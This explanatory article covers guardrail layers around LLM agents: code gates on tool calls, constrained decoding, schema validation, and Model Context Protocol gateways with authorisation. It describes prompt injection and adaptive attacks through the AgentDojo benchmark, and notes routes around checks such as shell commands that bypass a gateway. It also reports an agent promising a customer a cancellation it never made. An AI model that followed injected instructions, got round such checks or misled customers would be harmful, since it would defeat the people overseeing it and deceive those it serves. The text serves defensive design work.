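# Wrappers and guardrail layers around LLM agents: what they enforce and how far they can be relied on

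## What a wrapper does and where it sits around an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can cancel a flight, send an email or delete a file only if another program reads its output, recognises a request in it and carries the request out. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where its output can trigger actions and the results come back to it as new input. The harness is all the software that runs the agent, meaning the loop, prompts, tools, memory and checks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness and splits the harness into six parts: what the model can observe, the context it works from, the control loop, the actions open to it, the stored state, and a layer for verification and governance.

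A wrapper is any component of the harness that sits between the model and its users, data or tools and checks or fixes what passes between them. Some wrappers only translate between formats, while those that can stop an action are called guardrails.

### One request through the loop

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a test around the service desk of an invented airline. It has a database of reservations, tools that read and change the database, a written policy, and a second language model that plays the customer. A successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), keeps the airline. One of its customers, Sophia Taylor, has a family emergency and wants to cancel a basic-economy ticket that cost $128 and carries no insurance. The policy does not allow it. The request goes through the loop like this:

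1. The harness assembles the model's input from the airline's policy, a description of each tool and the customer's message.
2. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here it asks for the details of Taylor's reservation.
3. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the model's input: basic economy, no insurance.
4. The model produces its next output. This ought to be a refusal. It may instead be a second tool call, one that cancels the reservation, and then the harness runs that too and the database changes.
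5. When the model produces ordinary text, the harness sends it to the customer and waits for a reply.

The model only outputs proposed actions, and nothing happens to the ticket unless the harness carries one out. A developer who cannot retrain the model or see inside it can therefore still decide which actions take effect.

### Where a check can stand

Text or data passes between the model and the outside world at four points in this loop, and a developer can put a check at each one.

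| Place | What the check inspects | A question it could settle in Taylor's case |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The customer's message, before the model reads it | Does the message concern a booking at all? |
| Tool call | The function and its arguments, before the harness runs them | Does the policy allow the cancellation of this ticket? |
| Tool result | The returned data, before the model reads it | Does the record contain text that looks like an order to the agent? |
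| Final answer | The reply, before the customer reads it | Does the reply promise a refund that nobody has made? |

*Multimodal Guardrails*, an entry in a catalogue of design patterns from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, also places guardrails in a layer between the model and every other component. It lists extra computation on live traffic and hard-to-explain decisions as drawbacks.

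The tool call is the most important point to check for preventing damage, because it is the last step before something changes. A check on the customer's message comes too early to tell what the agent will do, and a check on the final answer comes after the database has changed. But checking tool calls is not enough. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a run of Taylor's case in which the agent promised her it would cancel the ticket, but the conversation ended before it made the call. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the database had not changed. A check on tool calls would have had nothing to block, and a real customer would have been misled by the agent's promise.

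At any of the four places, the check can allow the item, block it, rewrite it or refer it to a person. A rewrite might remove personal data from a message before the model reads it. The conversation can continue after a block. The gate in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), for example, reports a block to the model as an ordinary tool error, so the agent can explain the refusal to the customer.

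### Making behaviour uniform and restricting it

One job of a wrapper is to make behaviour uniform. Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, point out that OpenAI and Anthropic use different formats for tool definitions, arguments and results, so a tool written for one company's format needs separate work before it runs with the other's. An adapter translates between such formats. Schemas (machine-readable descriptions of a message's fields and types) and shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol serve the same purpose.

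The wrapper's other job is to restrict the agent's behaviour, which a uniform format does not do. A call to cancel Taylor's ticket can follow the required format exactly and still break the airline's policy. Menzo and colleagues make a similar point about physics software, where format checks reduce the number of invalid calls but do not establish that a calculation makes physical sense.

A wrapper that restricts nothing can still change what an agent is able to do, sometimes greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions and that people can solve in full. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives the same model headline scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. These scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, the model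 scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively.

The difference lies in memory. With the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The benchmark's official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. OpenAI has an interest in the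 higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests on Astra point the same way. ARC Prize still considers the Standard harness the fair basis for comparing companies.

Any score for a model is therefore a score for that model in a particular harness, and there is no reason to think safety results are different. A guardrail that performs well in one harness needs to be tested again in the next.

### An instruction is not a check

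The airline's policy reaches the agent through the system prompt, the text that the harness places before the conversation. *τ²-Bench* uses this prompt to instruct the agent to refuse requests that violate the policy and to get an explicit yes from the customer before changing a booking. Such an instruction works only as far as the model follows it. A check in code runs outside the model, on the call the model already produced, so it gives the same result whether the model read the policy correctly, misread it or gave in to a customer's emotional appeal.

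Yao and colleagues built some restrictions into the tools. For example, if the agent tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other restrictions, such as the baggage allowance and the cancellation rules, exist only in the policy text. The agent enters the number of bags the customer must pay for, and the tool accepts it without checking the allowance. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* notes that the policy document contains two warnings that the booking interface does not check the cancellation rules. If the agent asks to cancel a ticket, the tool cancels it even when the rules forbid it.

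*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) turns the cancellation rule into code. Its gate denies a cancellation unless the booking is in business class, the airline cancelled the flight, the customer has insurance that covers the reason, or the customer booked within the past 24 hours. Taylor's ticket meets none of these conditions, so the gate would refuse the call no matter how the agent arrived at it.

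*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. When an agent with a fairly small model (26 billion parameters) had the airline's policy in its prompt, 234 of its 353 state-changing calls (66.3%) broke the clauses used for scoring. With a gate in code, 3 of 116 did (2.6%). The 66.3% depends heavily on a strict reading of the rule about customer confirmation, and a more permissive reading lowers it to 36.8%. The paper is also a company's preprint about its own system. A stronger model would probably break fewer rules with the prompt alone, but compliance would still depend on the model's judgement.

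### The reference monitor

Computer security arrived at this principle half a century ago. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might be hostile and able to write programs. His panel recommended building on the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

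- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system invokes it on every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used the HIS 635, a commercial system of the time, to show how a design fails. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. If the operating system itself is counted as the check, then the check ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify.

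The requirements carry over to agents fairly directly. A coding agent that can edit files must not be able to edit the rules of its own gate. A person can read and fully test a short rule about cancellations, but not a language model judge that estimates whether an action breaks a rule. The analogy fits less well in two ways. Anderson saw little chance of securing a system by adding protection afterwards, and a wrapper is such an addition to the model, though a developer can design the harness around it from the start. His monitor also looked up permissions in a table, while an airline's policy contains phrases that somebody has to interpret.

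### Four questions to ask of any wrapper

1. Is the message well formed? A cancellation call has to name a real tool and put the reservation number in the right field. Otherwise the harness cannot run it, and a check cannot reliably read it.
2. Does the action reach the check? If the agent can also run a script that writes to the database, a perfect gate on the cancellation tool protects nothing. Researchers can measure what share of an agent's actions a check covers.
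3. Is the check's verdict right? The answer can depend on timing. In one airline task the correct course was to upgrade a basic-economy booking and then change its flights. The agent requested the flight change before the upgrade, and the gate in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* correctly refused a call that would have been fine one step later.
4. Does the written policy cover the harm? The airline forbids changes to basic-economy flights, but *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that the policy is silent on cancelling and rebooking to the same effect. In one task of this sort the benchmark expects the agent to hand the customer over to a person. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, had used cancelling and rebooking as their example of a good alternative to offer. Better enforcement cannot resolve a disagreement about what the rule is.

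A check can err by letting through a forbidden item (a miss) or by stopping a permitted one (a false block). The miss rate is the share of all forbidden items that the check lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of all permitted items that it stops. The 2.6% from Yu and colleagues is the share of violations among all state-changing calls, including permitted ones, so it is neither rate. Both rates matter because either is trivial to reduce to zero alone. For example, a gate that refuses everything has no misses, but it also stops every permitted item.

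### Prompt injection and the AgentDojo benchmark

Taylor wants something she cannot have, but she is not attacking the system. An attacker can use prompt injection, placing text in the data an agent reads that the model then follows as if it were the user's instruction. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to language models working directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. The paper calls an injection indirect when it arrives in third-party material, such as an email or a web page, and also uses "direct injection" for a user's own attempt to override the system prompt. At the airline desk, an indirect injection would arrive in a tool result and cause harm through a later tool call.

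Attackers also design attacks with a particular defence in mind, which are called adaptive attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that it is very easy to build a defence against any one specific attack, so success against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence. Even a crude form of adaptation, picking the most effective of four standard wordings for each task, raised the attack success rate by a further 10%. Anderson made the same complaint about the teams that tested computers in his day by trying to break in. If a team failed, the security of the system was still unknown.

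AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, tests agents in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Every user task is paired with every attacker goal in the same setting, so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals give 144 cases, and the four settings together give 629. The attacker's text sits in data that the agent reads while doing the user's task. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulated setting to determine whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. The designers chose code over a language model because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model judging the result. The benchmark reports three figures: benign task success, the share of user tasks the agent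 completes with no attack present; the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the user's task without harmful side effects; and the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. The 2024 scores describe models now long out of date, but the design remains in use. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, puts a guard model in front of tool execution in AgentDojo and measures both attack success and task success.

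## Fixed formats for tool calls

A model produces text, but calling a function that cancels reservations requires the function's name and a set of arguments. The harness has to convert the text into that call.

### From text to a call

Developers describe each tool to the model with a name, a sentence or two on what the tool does, and a schema for its arguments. Most use JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields with values, and JSON Schema, a standard language for writing schemas. Tool servers that follow the Model Context Protocol supply their descriptions in the same form. Suppose the airline's cancellation tool takes a reservation number and one of three reasons. Its description could look like this:

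```json
{
  "name": "cancel_reservation",
  "description": "Cancels a whole reservation.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "reservation_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z0-9]{6}$"},
      "reason": {"enum": ["change_of_plan", "airline_cancelled", "illness"]}
    },
    "required": ["reservation_id", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The pattern requires six capital letters or digits, the "enum" line limits the reason to three values, and the last two settings make both fields compulsory and forbid any others. The harness uses the description as follows:

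1. It adds the description to the model's input.
2. The model writes a call in the format it learned in training, usually a marker with the tool's name followed by the arguments in JSON.
3. A parser finds the marker and converts the text after it into fields and values. This fails if, say, a closing bracket is missing.
4. A validator compares the result with the schema. It rejects a missing reservation number or a fourth reason.
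5. If the call passes, it goes on to any further checks and then runs. If it fails, the harness sends the model an error message and the model tries again.

### SWE-agent's commands and syntax check

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which describes an early coding agent, provides evidence of how much such feedback can matter. The agent's model had to fix real bugs in Python projects, using the ordinary Linux shell and a small set of commands for searching files, viewing 100 lines at a time and replacing a range of lines. When the model's output was malformed, the harness returned an error message and prompted the model again until the format was right. The harness then deleted all but the first error message to keep the model's input uncluttered.

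Edits also had to pass a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes without running it. If an edit introduced a serious syntax error, the harness discarded the edit and showed the model the error and the surrounding code. Yang and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the interface one at a time, using the same model (GPT-4 Turbo) and the same 300 tasks.

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
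| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Whole file shown instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
| Linux shell only | 11.0% |

Guo and colleagues credit this work with the first empirical demonstration that interface design matters for agents. The syntax check accounts for only nine tasks of the gain, which is weak evidence alone, but the record of failed edits supports the same conclusion. On the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, 51.7% of runs had at least one failed edit. An edit attempt had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%.

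More structure did not always help. Showing search results one at a time was worse than having no search commands, because the agent tended to go through every result until it ran out of money or context. The syntax check also could not detect fixes that were wrong or too narrow, which accounted for about half of the unsolved tasks (52.0%, as classified by another model). GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, so the percentages are of historical interest.

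### Constrained decoding

A retry costs another request to the model, and it can fail too. Constrained decoding avoids format errors by preventing the model from producing them. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model picks one. Constrained decoding intervenes before the pick:

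1. A program compares the text so far with the schema and works out which tokens could come next in a valid output.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is called masking.
3. It rescales the rest so that they add up to one: p′(t) = p(t)/Z for each legal token t, where Z is the total probability of the legal tokens.
4. The software picks a token from the new distribution, adds it to the text and starts again, until the output is complete.

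Take Sophia Taylor, who wants to cancel because of a family emergency. Suppose the model has written the call up to the opening quotation mark of the reason. With invented probabilities, the next step looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Legal? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| family | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| change | 0.20 | Yes | 0.50 |
| airline | 0.16 | Yes | 0.40 |
| illness | 0.04 | Yes | 0.10 |
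| All others | 0.10 | No | 0 |

Here Z = 0.20 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.40, so the probability of "change" becomes 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. The model's most likely token, "family", cannot appear. If the software picks "change", the only allowed continuation is "_of_plan", so its probability becomes 1 whatever the model assigned to it.

For a short list of values, the legal tokens can be tracked with a finite automaton, which is a set of states with a list of permitted next steps for each. According to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), Willard and Louf worked out in 2023 how to build such an automaton over a model's whole vocabulary. JSON objects can be nested to any depth, so a full parser also has to track which brackets are still open.

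Enforcing a format can be slow because the program has to check every token in the vocabulary at every step. XGrammar, a widely used library, sorts most tokens in advance as legal or illegal in a given state, and checks only the uncertain ones while the model is writing. Agents are harder to handle because the required format changes partway through an output. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write freely until it produces a marker with a tool's name. The decoder then enforces that tool's schema until the call is complete, and returns to free text.

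Constrained decoding also needs access to the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that this ruled out models available only through an API such as OpenAI's. OpenAI and other providers have since built schema enforcement into their services, so customers send a schema with the request and rely on the provider to enforce it.

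### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking checks whether a token can still lead to a valid output. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that it ignores how probable the valid continuations are. The result can therefore differ a lot from what one would get by letting the model generate freely and discarding invalid outputs.

Suppose that after "airline" the model would write "_delay" with probability 0.9 and "_cancelled" with probability 0.1, and that the endings of the other two reasons are certain. The model's own probabilities for the complete reasons are then 0.20 for "change_of_plan", 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.016 for "airline_cancelled" and 0.04 for "illness". They add up to 0.256. Restricting the model's distribution to valid outputs means dividing each by this total:

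| Reason | Model's distribution, valid outputs only | Token-by-token masking |
|---|---|---|
| change_of_plan | 78% | 50% |
| airline_cancelled | 6% | 40% |
| illness | 16% | 10% |

Masking produces "airline_cancelled" more than six times as often as it should, because once the software has picked "airline", it can only finish with "_cancelled", however unlikely that ending was.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a starker example. A grammar accepts five-digit strings of zeros and ones, except that a string starting with 0 may contain only zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings, 16 of which start with 1. If the model considers all strings equally likely, 00000 should come up once in 17 times. With masking it comes up half the time, because the model picks 0 as the first digit half the time and the grammar then allows only zeros.

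The correct probability of a valid output x is p(x) divided by the sum of p(y) over all valid outputs y. There are usually too many valid outputs to compute that sum, so researchers have to approximate it.

The distortion could matter for Taylor's airline, whose policy allows a cancellation if the airline cancelled the flight. A gate that relied on the "reason" field could approve her request based on a false reason that the decoder had made likely. It would be safer for the gate to look up the flight's status in the database.

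*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found that limiting tool names to a fixed list raised one model's rate of correct tool selection from 49.5% to 78.1%. On a different test, the same restriction lowered a smaller model's reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9%. According to the paper, the list probably led the smaller model to name a tool even when none was suitable, although the list included options such as "None".

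### How often outputs match their schema

Enforcement makes the largest difference for models that often get the format wrong. Li and colleagues tested four Llama models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Without enforcement, 51.94% of Llama-3.1-70B's calls were schema-valid and 45.60% were correct. With enforcement, 100% were schema-valid and 86.41% were correct. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B reached 77.75% correct with enforcement, well above the larger model without it. The developers were testing their own library, on models from 2024, but the gain is large and easy to explain, since a malformed call can never count as correct.

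The guarantee holds only if the decoding library supports everything in the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six libraries and services on most of a collection of 9,558 schemas, the majority of them from real software. The paper reports how many schemas each one accepted without an error, and how many of those it then produced valid output for. The table gives the results for schemas from a function-calling dataset and for a set of long, complicated schemas from GitHub.

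| | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Hard schemas: accepted | Hard schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | not reported |

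The open libraries all ran a one-billion-parameter model, while OpenAI and Google used their own models, so the rows are not fully comparable. Many of Outlines' failures were timeouts. The results are from January 2025, and the software has changed since. The benchmark comes from the project that develops Guidance, which did best among the open libraries.

The systems fail in different ways. OpenAI's service rejected most of the hard schemas, but its output was valid whenever it accepted one. XGrammar accepted more schemas but enforced some of them only in part. It allowed invalid data in 38 of the 45 feature categories in the official JSON Schema test suite, while Guidance did so in one. Partial enforcement is the worse failure for a guardrail because the developer believes a limit applies when it does not. An ordinary validator after the decoder catches the invalid output and adds little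 overhead.

Newer models mostly follow a schema without enforcement. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and asked for the answer as JSON. GPT-5.4 matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 86.9% of the time on 115 long meeting transcripts. With the provider's schema enforcement on, the match rate for the transcripts rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but fell to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. None of the three reached 100%, possibly because the test limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, and a decoder cannot complete an object if the output stops halfway. A harness therefore still needs a parser and a plan for errors, even with enforcement on.

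### The dispute over formats and reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reason significantly worse when they must answer in a format such as JSON or XML, and that stricter formats generally do more harm. If this is right, the fixed formats that make tool calls reliable also make the model's decisions worse.

Will Kurt, who works on constrained decoding, replied that the decline came from poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues tested three of the disputed tasks with Llama-3.1-8B and found small gains from enforcement. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the library. Their format put the reasoning field before the answer field, so the model could work through the problem before answering. They tested the effect of masking, so their results do not settle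 whether asking for JSON itself hurts performance.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, using maths, science and logic problems. Across six open-weight models (models that anyone can download), average accuracy was 61.5% with free-form answers, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when a grammar enforced the format alongside a similar prompt. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% with relatively little further loss of accuracy.

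A plausible explanation is that a fixed format leads the model to write out less of its reasoning before it answers. Formatted answers were usually shorter than free-form ones, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most. Two remedies fit this explanation. Letting the model answer freely and then converting the answer to the required format in a second request significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad first improved results in 43 and worsened them in 11.

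Three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) performed no worse on average when the prompt requested a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise found that a format can be harmless for strong models but very harmful for weak ones.

However, enforcing a format can reduce accuracy considerably. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B, while requesting JSON changed it by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Lee and colleagues found the reverse on average, and Geng and colleagues measured gains on Llama-3.1-8B, so the outcome must depend on the task, the prompt or the software as well as the model. Even in Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on maths problems under an XML grammar, often because it filled the answer field with placeholder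 text, but lost nothing under a JSON schema.

The original objection was therefore partly right. Fixed formats can harm reasoning, especially in weaker models that have no room to reason first, but the harm is avoidable. It is unclear how much of this applies to tool calls, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling. An agent that reasons in free text before it starts a call already separates reasoning from formatted output, which worked in their tests. Developers can measure the effect on their own agent by comparing its accuracy with and without enforcement, using the model and schemas they plan to deploy.

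### Valid calls that are wrong

A well-formed output can still contain false values. In tests by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 matched the schema in 99.3% of cases, but only 79.8% of the values were correct. The scoring was strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the reference answer was "American", so the true error rate is probably lower. The researchers also work for a company with its own model in the ranking. Even so, all 21 models scored much higher on matching the schema than on getting the values right, and enforcing the schema on the transcripts changed value accuracy by only −0.7 to +3.3 points.

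*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested whether actions that fit a schema are also correct, using 300 invented restaurant orders and four open models. Some orders were impossible or unsafe, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. With schema enforcement on, every output from every model was valid. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, handled 81.3% of the orders exactly right and accepted none that it should have refused. The weakest, Gemma-2-2B, got 2.0% right and wrongly accepted unsafe or impossible orders in 41.7% of all cases, including the satay noodles. The menu was tiny and the models were not the strongest available, so these rates do not predict how a real ordering system would perform.

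Li recommends checking each valid order against the menu and the safety rules before it runs. If the check fails, the system should ask the customer a question rather than repair the order automatically. Taylor's ticket needs the same kind of check. The schema can confirm that the reservation number has six characters and that the reason is one of three values. But the harness needs a rule check with access to the booking records to find out whether the airline cancelled her flight, or whether the policy allows her to cancel.

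## The Model Context Protocol and its gateways

The airline in the earlier examples wrote its own tools, so it can put a rule check beside them. Many agents also use tools that other organisations write and run, such as calendars, company databases and payment services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, specifies how a harness finds such tools, calls them and receives the results. Because every call has the same form, a single program, called a gateway, can sit between the harness and all its tools and check each call.

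### Hosts, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program:

- The host is the application that a person uses, such as a coding assistant. It runs the model, keeps the full conversation and handles permissions, so it corresponds to the harness.
- A client is a component inside the host that communicates with exactly one server.
- A server offers tools, and sometimes data and prompt templates as well. It can run on the user's own computer or somewhere on the internet.

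A server should receive only the information it needs. It should not be able to read the whole conversation or see what other servers are doing.

MCP connections used to begin with a handshake. The client sent the protocol version and the optional features it supported, the server replied with its own, and only then could the client ask for tools. Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the November 2025 revision required this exchange. The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, removes it. The client now states its version and capabilities in every request, and it can make a separate discovery call to learn the server's capabilities first. The client's stated capabilities include whether the host can pass a server's question on to the user, which matters a good deal for safety.

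The client then requests the list of tools. The server returns descriptions like the earlier one for the cancellation tool, and it can add annotations, which are short labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a call. Here is a shortened call to cancel Sophia Taylor's ticket, with an invented reservation number:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: cancel_reservation
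Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "cancel_reservation",
            "arguments": {"reservation_id": "Q4X7LM",
                          "reason": "change_of_plan"}}}
```

If the airline's server checks its own rules, it could respond like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
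            "content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "Fare rules do not allow cancellation."}],
            "isError": true}}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. A malformed request or a call to an unknown tool produces a protocol error, which the model probably cannot fix. A refusal like the one above is a tool execution error, which the client should pass on to the model.

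### Authorisation

Authorisation is optional in MCP. For servers on the internet that do use it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft version of the standard behind most "log in with..." buttons. The process works as follows:

1. The client sends a request without credentials. The server rejects it and points to a document that names its authorisation server, the service that handles logins.
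2. The client opens a browser page at the authorisation server and states which MCP server it wants to use. The user logs in and approves the access.
3. The client receives a one-time code and exchanges it for an access token.
4. The client attaches the token to every later request, and the MCP server checks that the token is valid and meant for that server.

A token can carry limited permissions, for example to read files but not change them. If a call needs more, the server rejects it and names the missing permission, and the client can ask the user for approval. A server must not pass the client's token to another service. It needs a separate token to call that service, so a token for one service does not give access to others.

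All of this establishes who may use a tool, but not whether a particular call is right. If the airline's agent holds a token that permits cancellations, the token is valid for Taylor's ticket even though the policy doesn't allow her to cancel it.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the differences from the previous revision. Several of them affect checks:

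- The protocol no longer has sessions, so any copy of a server can answer any request. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier to send back with later calls.
- A server that needs an answer from the user in the middle of a call returns a result marked "input required". The client gets the answer and sends the call again with the answer attached. Previously the server needed an open connection to the client.
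- Requests over the internet must carry the method and the tool name in their headers, as in the example above.
- The revision deprecates dynamic client registration, which lets a client register itself with an authorisation server automatically.

According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's release announcement, the headers let a gateway route and authorise requests without reading the message body. The gateway can therefore enforce a rule such as "this agent may never cancel bookings" from the headers alone, but for the airline's actual rule it also needs the reservation number to look up the fare. Servers can mark individual arguments for copying into headers, but the specification warns against copying passwords or personal data.

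Ending sessions also makes some policies harder to enforce. A rule such as "send nothing outside the company after reading customer records" depends on earlier calls, so without sessions a gateway has to keep its own history and work out which requests belong to the same agent run.

Developers may be slow to adopt these changes. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that many clients still used a deprecated method of connecting to servers, and that adoption of its replacement was 27.9%.

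### Security duties and what the protocol cannot enforce

The specification assigns duties to both sides, with "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Duty | Side | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Validate tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean the outputs | Server | Must |
| With authorisation in use, accept only tokens issued for this server | Server | Must |
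| Distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server | Client | Must |
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Client | Should |
| Show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server | Client | Should |
| Validate results before the model reads them | Client | Should |
| Keep a log of tool use | Client | Should |

The specification recommends, but does not formally require, that hosts ask for user consent before calling a tool. The overview in the November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case. The draft overview of the later revision by Model Context Protocol explains that the word marks a formal requirement only when it is in capitals. The page on tools uses "SHOULD", in capitals, for keeping a person in the loop who can deny calls.

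The overview also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This is because the server receives the same tool call whether or not a person approved it, and the protocol has no field in which a host could prove that it asked for approval.

Annotations have a similar weakness, since they are the server's own claims about its tools. In a March 2026 post, the project suggested that a host might automatically approve a tool marked read-only by a trusted server and ask for confirmation when a tool is marked destructive (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This works if the labels are true, but a careless or malicious developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and nothing in the protocol would reveal it. The description that the model reads can be false in the same way. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends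 that clients compare descriptions with the code, or allow only approved tools, before a model sees them.

### How a gateway works

To the agent, a gateway looks like an ordinary MCP server, while to the real servers it looks like a client. It can therefore check calls without any change to the model. In the airline's case it would work like this:

1. The gateway receives the agent's request for a list of tools, collects the lists from all the servers behind it and removes the tools this agent may not use.
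2. The agent sends a call. The gateway reads the agent's identity, the tool name and the arguments.
3. It applies a policy, which a developer can write in code or in a special policy language. The policy might look up reservation Q4X7LM and find a basic-economy ticket without insurance.
4. It forwards the call, refuses it or holds it until a person decides. If it refuses, it can return a tool execution error.
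5. It records the call and the decision, and it can inspect the result before the model reads it.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) describes a gateway that filters tools in the first step. Each tool has labels such as "payments", each agent has a role, and a file lists the labels open to each role. The model never sees tools that its agent's role doesn't allow. The paper calls the added delay negligible compared with a model's typical response time of half a second to 30 seconds, but it measured the delay only for listing tools and on a single machine.

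The gateway has to identify tools correctly. Two servers can both offer a tool named "search", so a rule that refers only to "search" could apply to the wrong one. To avoid this, the specification recommends adding something like a server identifier to the name. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares how seven gateways handle such collisions, among other features.

A gateway also protects nothing if the agent can connect to the servers directly. *Mandato* (2026) proposes that the servers accept connections only from the gateway, which proves its identity with a cryptographic certificate. The component that intercepts calls is small and fails closed, meaning it blocks calls when it cannot get a decision. This design comes close to Anderson's reference monitor for all MCP traffic, but it doesn't cover actions that bypass the gateway, such as shell commands.

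Even when a call to delete a file passes through a gateway, the gateway usually cannot tell whether the user asked for the deletion, because the host keeps the conversation. Gateways are well suited to rules about identities, tools, arguments and records. The host can more easily ask the user what they meant.

### Messages between agents

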